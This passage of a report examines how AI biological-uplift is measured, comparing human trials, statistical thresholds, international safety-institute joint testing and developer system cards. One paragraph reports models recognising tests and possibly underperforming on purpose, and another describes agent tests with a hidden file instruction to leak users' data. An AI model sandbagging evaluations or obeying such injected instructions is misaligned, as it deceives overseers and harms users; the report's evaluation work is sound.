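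Zhang and colleagues ran a broader study with eight sets of biology tasks, all done on a computer. Ten people from non-scientific fields answered the shorter questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus several models. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did the longer design and coding tasks, and most of them did one task each. Zhang and colleagues report that novices were "4.16× more accurate" with models, but this figure is also an odds ratio. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%.

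On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28% and experts scored 22%. The novices also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and worked without AI. The comparison shows that a novice with models and plenty of time can match a hurried specialist on these questions, but it doesn't show that the two are equally capable.

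Thresholds for novel threats concern experts, so testing them requires trials with experts. In two such trials, Anthropic reported that a model raised scores by factors of 1.82 and 1.97, but gave no uncertainty interval for either figure. In the trial that produced the 1.97 figure, PhD-level biologists worked on a written virology task, some with Claude Opus 4.5 and others with only the internet. In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with the model scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, a factor of 1.7. Reviewers judged none of the plans fully viable. The size of the ratio depends on how hard the task is and how well the comparison group does, so the lower factor doesn't mean that the newer model helps less. Developers can still act on results like these. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials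 with novices contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

Larger studies of this kind are possible but laborious. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one from this July, in which researchers compared the effect of access to an unreleased model with that of access to the internet. They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered, and checked every registration by hand. This left 527 usable "red teams", divided among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks and three experimental groups. If the teams were divided evenly, each experimental group had about 44 working on biology.

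None of these studies includes laboratory work. A written plan that experts rate as feasible is evidence about the planning stage, and the arithmetic in the last section showed that this stage may add little when the practical stages are the bottleneck.

### A trial in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. From June to August 2025, the participants had eight weeks to teach themselves five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, without using a dangerous one. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group with only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The instructions stated only the goal of each task, and participants had to choose their materials from a stock list that included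 irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Because only nine people succeeded, two more successes among participants with models would have raised the ratio to 1.2.

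The more detailed results are somewhat more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then used a statistical model to pool the evidence from all five tasks, and estimated the uplift for a typical task at 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Active Site, the organisation behind the trial, describes the outcome in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, as no significant advantage on the most demanding measure but a positive trend.

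The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows how to hold the equipment and what healthy cells look like. In the DNA task, people with models asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, since the models often recommended wrong sequences and reagents. Over the weeks, people with models came to think the models were less helpful, while people without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

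The UK AI Security Institute considers the models more helpful. It says that in its internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It has not yet published success rates or a comparison group. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the cell-growing task and found no sign that heavier users did better. Neither finding can establish whether heavier use improves success, because participants chose how much to use the model, and the keenest may have put more effort into everything.

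A trial like this is slow and expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, for a total of more than 22,000 paid hours in the laboratory, and the results came out six months after the last session. The trial also covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. It left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with models released in 2026, or one that measures how much models help experts with laboratory work.

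### Why the laboratory and the computer studies differ

Zhang's and Hong's participants used models of about the same age, so newer models can't explain the gap. Part of the gap is only apparent, because the odds ratio of 4.16 reflects a three-and-a-half-fold increase. That is still much larger than 1.42.

The most likely explanation is that a model can do a computer task for the person. On most of Zhang's benchmarks, the best model working alone scored higher than novices with models, and novices who deferred more to the model tended to do better, so copying its answer was a good strategy. In a laboratory, a person who has the correct answer still has to carry out the procedure with steady hands and notice when something looks wrong.

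The participants may also have differed in how well they used the models. Some of Zhang's participants had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, and 83.1% of those with models tried to verify the models' answers. Hong's participants had four hours of general training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret images. The three core laboratory tasks were so hard as a set that very few people in either group completed all of them, which could hide a real difference between the groups.

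The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured help with information and design, while Hong and colleagues measured mainly whether that help carried over to physical work. A threshold defined only as "doubles a novice's success" doesn't specify which of these counts.

### Reading a result against a threshold of 2

The table compares the published results with a doubling.

| Study | Task | Reported uplift | As a ratio of success rates or scores | Above a doubling? |
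|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Novices write protocols | Odds 4.7 times as high (2.8 to 7.9) | Depends on the internet group's rate | Unclear |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices do computer tasks | Odds 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) | About 3.5 (2.4 to 5.3) | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices do a typical laboratory task | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | The same | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Experts do written tasks | 1.82 and 1.97, no intervals | The same | Unclear |

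In Hong's estimate for a typical task, a ratio of 1 would mean that the models made no difference. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 contains both 1 and the threshold of 2, so the trial has not shown that the models helped or that they stayed below the threshold. "No significant effect" therefore describes the result correctly but is a poor reason for reassurance. As in the last section's invented example, the verdict depends on how much certainty an institute requires, because the best estimate is below the threshold and the top of the interval is above it.

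Anterola and colleagues would use the 90th percentile of the estimated uplift, which can be calculated roughly from Hong's intervals if the uncertainty is assumed to follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. For a typical task, it is about 2.1, just over the threshold. For the three core tasks together, Hong and colleagues' statistical model gives an uplift of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, and the 90th percentile is about 1.9, just under the threshold. Both results come from the same people, models and data, so the verdict depends on whether the threshold applies to one task or to a sequence of them. This is only an illustration, because Anterola's floor has further conditions, but institutes that share a threshold would need to settle this point in advance.

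Anthropic's figure of 1.97 is just below 2, and an uncertainty interval of only 10% in either direction would run from about 1.8 to 2.2. Without one, readers cannot tell whether the trial was precise enough to distinguish a model just below the threshold from one well above it, or whether the increase from 1.82 to 1.97 reflects more than chance.

Another problem with the laboratory trial and Zhang's study is that participants could use models from several companies. This is realistic, since an attacker could do the same, but it means the results measure the combined effect of the leading models. No regulator could use these results to decide which model had crossed a threshold.

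### How measurements fail

Saturation is the easiest failure to spot, because the leading models all score near the maximum and their order changes from one run to the next. A test can also stop being useful long before it saturates. On the UK institute's troubleshooting questions, the best model could still gain about 17 points, but every frontier model already beats the experts, so "better than experts at troubleshooting" would be useless as a threshold today. A new model's score on these questions could still show progress, but not whether the model had become dangerous.

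One sign of weak elicitation is that scores jump when testers try harder. The UK institute's staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model for cyber tasks, and the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The institute says it may also underestimate the most that models can do in biology and other fields, because it often cannot train them further and does not give them as much computing time as possible. Another sign is that a model scores higher alone than with a person. On a molecular biology benchmark in Zhang's study, models alone scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. Whether the novices' lower score is a measurement error depends on the threshold. Their clumsy use of the model should count if the threshold concerns what ordinary beginners can do today, but both human studies probably understate what a determined beginner could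 do after months of practice. The threshold should therefore specify how much training the users get.

Some models can now also distinguish tests from normal use and change their behaviour in response, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026). Such a model might do poorly on dangerous tasks but well on harmless ones of the same difficulty, or it might mention the test in the reasoning it writes before answering. The UK institute searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for such reasoning. It found no model that wrote of deliberately doing badly, though in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. The search could catch only what the models wrote down, and the institute has shown that models can underperform subtly when instructed to. Trials with people may be less affected, because a beginner's questions about a failed experiment look much like any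 student's.

Wide or missing uncertainty intervals are signs of a small sample. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that difference. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial would need around 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Counting answers instead of people can hide how small a sample is. Zhang's ten non-scientists produced a large number of answers, but a few unusually skilled participants could have shifted the result.

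A badly chosen baseline can hide uplift or make it appear where there is none. On one of Zhang's virology tasks, both groups received the published paper the task was based on. Novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them, so the uplift disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper had already given everyone the main help a model would have provided, although they also accidentally left out part of the instructions. A few participants also found some benchmark questions posted in full online, which could have raised the internet group's score and made the models look less helpful.

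The difficulty of the task matters just as much. In Hong's cell-growing task, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. Even if every participant with a model had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.8, so no model could have reached a threshold of 2 on that task. On the three core tasks together, so few people succeeded that the ratio could hardly be estimated. A ratio is most informative when perhaps a tenth to a third of the comparison group succeeds, and testers can only find such a task by trying it on people first. Hong and colleagues ran a pilot and consulted experts, but still misjudged the difficulty in both directions.

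## Testing as a Network: the joint exercises and common methods

A shared threshold is only useful if two institutes that test the same model reach the same verdict. Members of the Network have run three joint exercises to learn how to test models together. None covered biology, but they are the most direct evidence the Network has published on whether institutes in different countries could get comparable biological results. Most of what made the institutes' scores differ, such as the wording of the instructions and how they marked answers, would affect a biology test just as much.

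| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | The US, UK and Singapore ran the tests, with input from other members |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages, hacking tasks | All ten members, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK |
| July 2025 | Not named | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, hacking tasks | Nine members, without the US, led by Singapore and the UK |

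### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the same school maths problems. The model got 96.4% right in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in the Singaporean one, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The American and Singaporean teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. When the three teams compared their code and the model's answers, they found they had set different limits on answer length and used different rules to extract the final answer. Once they had aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which means the set-up had caused about six in ten of the mistakes it first counted.

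The teams' scores on a reading test differed because they had put in different amounts of effort. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, and it scored 73.3 and 77.5 out of 100. The American team asked it to reason step by step, spent longer refining the instructions and got 82.7. If the three institutes had agreed on a threshold of 80, the American institute would have found that the model had crossed it, and the other two that it hadn't. They could not have predicted this disagreement from their uncertainty ranges, which were plus or minus 0.4 for the British score and 0.3 for the American, because these ranges cover chance variation within one method but not the much larger difference between methods.

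The members knew that models had probably saturated both tests. They accepted this because they wanted to practise testing together, not to learn anything new about the model's safety.

### Languages and judges

The American institute also tested Llama in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may explain some of the gap. In February 2025 the members tested two open models more closely across languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and Singapore ran them in ten languages. Another AI model judged whether each response was acceptable, and then people at the institutes who spoke the language judged the same responses.

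*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, with most languages slightly behind English. The AI judge's ratings differed from the human ratings on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model gave a warning followed by harmful content, and the AI judge rated the response acceptable because of the warning. Institutes that use AI models to grade biological answers would therefore have to check the graders separately in each language.

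The country where answers are marked can also affect the results. Canada's team judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law and found that some prompts no longer tested misuse. One concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A biological test could have the same problem if markers judged whether answers were "acceptable", but would mostly avoid it if they judged whether answers were correct and complete.

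The UK also tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks. It ran the 40 tasks in Cybench, a public benchmark, ten times each in two languages, for 800 attempts in total, and ran 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times. This time, the members agreed on the instructions and settings beforehand and read the results with the same software. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that the members found this saved time. It also warns readers not to treat any of the results as evidence that a model was unsafe or fit for release, so the exercise was not practice for applying a threshold.

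### Agents, and which settings matter

In July 2025 the members tested AI agents. In some tasks, the agent had to read a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to someone else. The agent passed if it did its job and ignored the instruction. Singapore ran 156 tasks about fraud and leaks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so the agents could do no real damage.

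*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other. The researchers ran each model only once per language, and a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks. The human markers sometimes disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without making it anonymous. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two AI judges disagreed with the human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases.

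The hacking part of the exercise was closer to a controlled experiment on testing methods. British, Australian and EU teams ran two open models, called E and F, on 119 tasks, starting from the same settings and changing one at a time. Most changes made little difference. The models did about as well with reworded instructions, one fewer tool, or twice the limit on the text they could process. Institutes may therefore not need to match every detail, but they can't assume the same details will be unimportant for other models. UK AISI points out that a low text limit could make a more capable model look weaker than it is.

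Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, did matter. Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse at high temperatures and Model F did not. They suspect this is because Model F's other settings ruled out the least likely words. Two institutes could therefore both report a temperature of 1.0 and still have run different tests. UK AISI's summary of the exercise swaps the two models. The full report says in several places that Model E was the one that did worse, so the mistake is probably in the summary, but a government that had read only the summary would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models.

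The number of attempts could matter even more. On the easier of the two sets of hacking tasks, Model F solved 57% of tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 49%. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, an institute that reports the average will publish a score of about 20%, while one that counts the task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds has an 89% chance of counting it. In hacking, a tester can see at once whether an attempt worked, but a beginner with ten different answers to a biology question may not know which is right. The average is therefore probably more relevant to a threshold about novices, and the best-of-ten score to a threshold about experts.

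### Why biology was missing

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count three published joint exercises, and the Network does not appear to have published a fourth. Its members have given no reason for leaving biology out, though they have explained why they chose some of the other subjects. Seah and colleagues say that criminals already use AI to write phishing emails and that companies are starting to use agents as assistants that handle personal data. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes leaks, fraud and cybersecurity as "priority risk areas" but doesn't compare them with biology.

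The most likely explanation is that the members could not freely share questions containing dangerous biological details. Most of the tasks they used came from public benchmarks, so they could share the questions, translations and answers. The British and American institutes have instead tested models for biological risks under their own agreements with developers.

### The guidance of 2026

The members began to turn their experience into common methods in 2026. In February they agreed that other evaluators should, in principle, be able to repeat a test. UK AISI noted at the time that they had not settled how much to share about tests of dangerous capabilities, how to spend limited time and money, or how far to standardise reports. In July, NAAIMES published guidance on automated testing, from choosing a test's purpose to looking for errors in the results.

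Evaluators should first write down what they want to measure and why a particular test measures it. For biology, "biological risk" would be too vague, while "the ability to find the mistake in a failed experiment" could work. They should then decide what to keep the same when they compare models. NAAIMES says evaluators should always mark answers by the same criteria, but may have to give different models different instructions. If the aim is to find the most a model can do, instructions that suit one model may make another look weak.

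During elicitation, testers who keep adjusting the instructions until the score goes up may only be fitting them to those particular questions. NAAIMES therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate groups: a handful for exploring how the model behaves, about 70% to 80% for improving the instructions, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score only.

NAAIMES calls these shares a rule of thumb and notes that testers with a very large set of questions would not need to use 70% to 80% of them to improve the instructions. It is hard to make a biology test that large because experts have to write the questions. Under this rule, the UK institute's set of just over 280 biology questions would leave 56 to 84 for the final score. If a model got 60% of 70 questions right, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 11 points in either direction, so two institutes that both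 followed the guidance could get scores ten points apart by chance.

Evaluators should start with a small run and keep full records of the model's answers and any AI judge's verdicts. They should also record the model version, the settings, the code and the company that hosted the model, since two companies may host the same model in ways that change its performance. NAAIMES advises comparing early results with the developer's own scores to catch such problems. This comparison might have caught an error like the Singaporean team's first maths score.

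The document has no section on biology or on thresholds. It assumes evaluators will use existing tests, whereas institutes have had to write many of their own for biology. It refers readers to guidance from RAND for studies of how much a model helps people. Its advice on records and marking would be useful in a biological test, but two institutes could follow all of it and still disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

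### What two institutes would have to agree on first

Two institutes could test how much the same model helps with biology, each make reasonable choices at every step in the table, and still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

| Decision | Two reasonable choices that could give different results |
|---|---|
| Model | Safeguards on, or off |
| Questions | English only, or several languages |
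| Effort | A day spent improving the instructions, or two weeks |
| Attempts | The average of ten answers, or the best of ten |
| Marking | Credit for a partly correct plan, or none |
| Comparison group | Novices with an hour for each task, or a week |
| Verdict | Act on the best estimate, or on the top of the range |

The joint exercises gave members some experience with most of these decisions, but not with the comparison group, because nobody recruited people to attempt the tasks with and without a model. The comparison group may be the hardest part of an uplift-based threshold to standardise. Two institutes would have to recruit people with similar skills, give them the same training and time, and make sure the internet-only group didn't get answers from an AI model built into a search engine.

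Writing these choices down before the test would also prevent an institute from picking whichever method gave the answer it preferred. NAAIMES calls this preregistration, in which evaluators agree on the experiments and even draft the report before they start work on the model. As a further precaution suggested by the pilot, both institutes could first run the whole test on an older model and go on to the new one only if their results were close enough. This would have revealed the difference in the maths scores before anything depended on it.

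Even so, the institutes shouldn't standardise everything. If the threshold concerns the most a model can do, identical instructions would make the results easier to compare but could leave the scores too low. It would be better to fix how much time and computing power each institute may use and agree on how to combine the results. The three scores on the pilot's reading test average 77.8, below the imaginary threshold of 80, but the highest is above it. The highest score is better evidence of what the model can do, as long as the team that got it kept its final questions separate. But the more institutes take part, the more likely one of them is to get a high score by luck, so the others should try its method before anyone acts on the result.

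### Open methods and secret questions

All this assumes that the institutes can show each other their questions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which accompanied the July guidance, argues that evaluators should be as open as they safely can. They should publish the purpose of a test, the method, the model's settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. But they should withhold hazardous questions, techniques for getting past safeguards, and enough of any test to keep developers from training on it.

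For a biological test, this means publishing how the evaluators wrote and checked the questions, along with some general information about the questions and possibly a few made-up examples. Only vetted people with a legitimate need would receive the questions themselves. The Canadian institute suggests that governments and members of the Network could see more than the public, and developers could receive detailed findings about weaknesses in their own models.

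This is sensible for research, but a threshold has consequences for the companies that cross it. Suppose governments agree that a model needs extra safeguards once it scores 70% on a secret biology test, and a company's model scores 72%. The company can't check whether the official answers are right, and outside scientists can't check whether the questions cover the practical stages that hold attackers back or only textbook knowledge. Such errors are a real possibility. In the pilot, three government teams needed to compare their code and the model's answers to explain a six-point difference in school maths scores.

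Publishing the test would solve this problem but create others. Some of the questions and answers could help an attacker directly. Developers might also train on them, perhaps by accident, and a model that had memorised the answers could cross the threshold without being any more dangerous. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could train its model to fail those questions.

The Canadian institute proposes keeping part of a test hidden. A model that scores 85% on the published questions and 70% on equally difficult hidden ones was probably trained on the published ones. But developers can also train a model on similar questions generated from the published ones, so the institute thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large share of the test. In biology, evaluators could publish only harmless questions anyway, and a model's score on those may not show how well it does on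 the dangerous ones.

The best compromise is probably for several institutes to hold the secret questions and check each other's work. They could publish the threshold's definition, the method and the experts' scores, and at least two of them could run the test independently. Outsiders would still have to trust the institutes, but they would no longer depend on a single institute to find its own mistakes.

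The members may not share that much. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) argues that the two institutes should give the Network some kinds of information and withhold others. The developer may also see the test questions if it runs the model on its own servers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) discusses using cryptography and special hardware to hide the test from the developer and the model from the tester.

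Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each joint exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the Network's only African member, marked answers in one exercise and wrote tasks in the next, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues note that this doesn't show whether Kenya could have repeated the test. But a member that doesn't run the biological test itself would have to take the result on trust, as the public would.

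## Biological tests under agreements between governments and developers

The Network's joint exercises mostly used open models, which the institutes could test without permission. To test an unreleased model for biological risk, an institute needs access from the developer. Two institutes that want to compare their results also need their governments to let them share. Britain and the United States have had agreements with developers and with each other since 2024, and that year they published two joint tests that included biology. They do not appear to have published another since. For later models, the public record consists mainly of short passages in developers' documents and the overall trends that UK AISI publishes.

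### What the two governments promised each other

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, five months after announcing their institutes. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes would develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including common methods and infrastructure, and run at least one joint test. They would also do research together and look into exchanging staff. The US Department of Commerce promised in *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* that the institutes would "work seamlessly with each other".

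All of these are intentions rather than obligations. The British minister who signed the memorandum described it to MPs in the same language, in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The promised joint test was of "a publicly accessible model", so the governments did not commit to testing unreleased models together, though they soon did. The summary mentions neither biology nor thresholds.

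The institutes also intended to share information about all their activities, as far as national laws and their contracts allowed. The memorandum therefore doesn't override a developer's contract that forbids UK AISI to pass on test results, so the developer could in effect decide what one government tells the other about its model. The two governments said they would develop similar partnerships with other countries, and the Network followed that November. A third country that joined such a partnership would face the same limit, because a developer's permission for one institute to see its model does not automatically extend to that institute's partners.

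### What a developer agrees to

The American institute announced its first agreements, with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the agreements as voluntary and focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

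According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST didn't say how many covered biology. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, which capability tests require. Experts from other US agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

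Under the agreements, the developer decides whether to act on what CAISI finds. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to delay a release. It says the agreements support information-sharing and give the US government a clear understanding of what models can do, but it doesn't mention telling other governments or publishing the results. Classified testing may let CAISI ask more dangerous and therefore more relevant questions about biology, but it makes the answers harder to share with the rest of the Network.

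UK AISI has agreements with leading companies too. In 2024 the two institutes said their agreements would let them test models more extensively after release.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

US AISI and UK AISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and they worked together on the methods and on interpreting the findings. They published their report, *Joint Pre-Deployment Test: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), on 19 November. A month later they published a similar report on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

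Both reports give biology results only from the American institute. UK AISI also tested biology but said each time that it was not publishing its findings. Readers therefore can't tell whether the two institutes reached the same conclusion about either model, and a shared threshold would depend on that agreement.

The American institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. It chose this benchmark because models already did about as well as experts on many textbook-style tests, so a slightly higher score on those would reveal little about risk. It ran five of the eight question sets, a total of 1,166 questions, and compared the models with PhD-level biologists. The report on Claude also compares it with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The report on o1 adds the upgraded Claude to the comparison.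 In the first two rows of the table, models could write and run code with biology software, because the biologists also had tools for those questions.

| Question set | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet against experts | o1 against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences | 600 | Slightly better | Somewhat worse |
| Planning multi-step DNA work | 33 | Much worse | Worse, or equal with 20 attempts |
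| Laboratory protocols | 108 | Much worse | Worse |
| Scientific figures | 181 | Much worse | Worse |
| Tables of data | 244 | Similar | Similar |

The institutes report the scores only in bar charts, so outsiders would have to estimate the numbers by eye. The comparison with experts also depends on several scoring choices.

The biologists could skip questions, but the models had to answer every one. To make the comparison fairer, US AISI gave the biologists the average score from random guessing on each question they skipped. For example, if each question has four possible answers and the biologists get 60 out of 100 right and skip 20, their score rises from 60% to 65%. A model that scored 62% would then beat the biologists only without the adjustment.

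With one attempt at each planning question, o1 did worse than the experts, but it matched them when US AISI asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. This method can help because the right answer can be a model's most common one even when most of its attempts are wrong. For example, if a model gives the right answer 9 times out of 20 and three wrong answers 4, 4 and 3 times, it is right 45% of the time, but its most common answer is correct. US AISI didn't repeat this with the sequence questions because asking 600 questions 20 times each would have cost too much.

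The test also had only 33 planning questions. If a model got about half of them right, the 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 17 percentage points in either direction, compared with 4 points for the 600 sequence questions. The test was therefore least precise on planning, which the institutes considered one of the three question sets most relevant to biological risk.

In the o1 test, US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that models had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Most models did worse on most of these, which suggests that the list of options had been helping them. But the strict marking also counted some near misses as wrong, such as when o1 answered 380 and the correct number was 379.

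US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn in the o1 report, as they did in the Claude report, that readers should not take the results as a sign of whether the model was safe or fit for release. The institutes had limited time with each model and spent much less on running it than it would have cost to hire a person, so they may have underestimated its abilities. For Claude, US AISI tested only ordinary research skills and left out knowledge of biological weapons. In the o1 report, it said it was still uncertain how the model's biological abilities would affect real-world risk, partly because it had no data from laboratory studies with people.

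The biological parts of the two reports neither set a threshold nor apply the developer's own. The tests couldn't have shown whether a model doubled a novice's chance of success, since no novices took part. The reports do describe the American method in detail, and another institute could repeat it on a public benchmark.

### From the o1 test to OpenAI's decision

At the time, OpenAI was using an earlier version of its safety framework, which had four levels of risk. The o1 system card, which describes o1's tests and safeguards, states that the company could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place (OpenAI, 2024).

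The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI rated the biological risk of its o1 models as medium. OpenAI found that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It considered the risk medium because such experts already know a lot and the models could not enable non-experts to create a threat.

The American institute found that o1 was weaker than PhD biologists on most of the question sets. This neither supports nor contradicts that reasoning, because OpenAI's rating depended on what non-experts could do with o1's help, which a comparison with experts does not measure.

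The institutes sent OpenAI their initial findings before the release, so the company could have taken them into account. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the American public summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, appeared afterwards. OpenAI wrote the threshold, applied it to its own model and made the final decision. The institutes expressly declined to say whether the model should be released.

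### What the newer system cards report

Government testing of Anthropic's models for biological risk continued after 2024. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both list red-teaming with CAISI among their biological results. Both exercises concerned AI Safety Level 4, the higher of the company's biological thresholds at the time.

In each card, the section on CAISI's work takes up less than a page. The biology sections of the two 2024 reports ran to six and seven pages and detailed the questions, tools and scoring. Because the developer now publishes the findings, it decides how much of an institute's work the public sees. The Opus 4.5 card also has a section on testing by UK AISI, but it is separate from the biological results.

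Anthropic's most important decision on biological risk in 2026 concerned a model it released in two forms in June. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without some of those safeguards, for a small number of vetted partners. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two lists tests by UK AISI under hacking, alignment and the monitoring of the model's reasoning, but no tests by any institute under biology. The outside contributors to the biological tests included the consultancy Deloitte and CAIS, a non-profit organisation distinct from CAISI.

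One or both institutes may still have tested the model's biological capabilities, since CAISI has tested models without publishing the results. UK AISI publishes biological findings in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but mainly as trends across models. A regulator in another member country could not learn from either publication whether Britain or the United States considered this model biologically dangerous.

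### Rulings made as a precaution

When tests can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, a developer may treat it as if it had. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to need stricter safeguards, so it released the model with them. Anthropic later called the decision precautionary. OpenAI treated GPT-5 similarly.

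This reverses the burden of proof. A developer acting as a precaution would add safeguards without waiting for proof when an estimate of uplift is too uncertain to show whether a model has crossed the threshold, as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Precaution makes sense when good evidence takes months to collect, especially if the safeguards cause ordinary users little inconvenience.

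Anthropic followed the same reasoning for Mythos 5 at its lower threshold, which concerns help with known kinds of weapons for people with a basic technical background. The company says it is hard to be fully confident that the model passes this threshold. It found that the model could save even experts substantial time and applied the matching protections, including real-time filters and security measures against theft of the model.

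Such rulings are less useful as evidence about where a threshold lies. Anthropic says that once it has the necessary safeguards in place, it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold. It released the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the biological protections it had used for Claude Opus 5, again "treating it as" having crossed the lower threshold. A list of models with these safeguards would show the Network which ones worried Anthropic, but not how much any of them helps a beginner.

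The company took a different approach at its higher threshold, for novel weapons, where it did not require itself to rule the capability out. If it had, it would probably have had to treat Mythos 5 as over the threshold. It concluded that the model had not crossed it, but admitted that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It judged that the model was too weak at coming up with new ideas and recovering from serious mistakes to replace most world-class specialists, but could probably speed up a well-funded expert team's work on a novel weapon and make success more likely.

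The strongest evidence that the model was near the threshold came from a harmless exercise about protecting a crop from disease. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with someone skilled at using AI models. After 16 hours, two of the three teams without a specialist had outperformed all three teams with one. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

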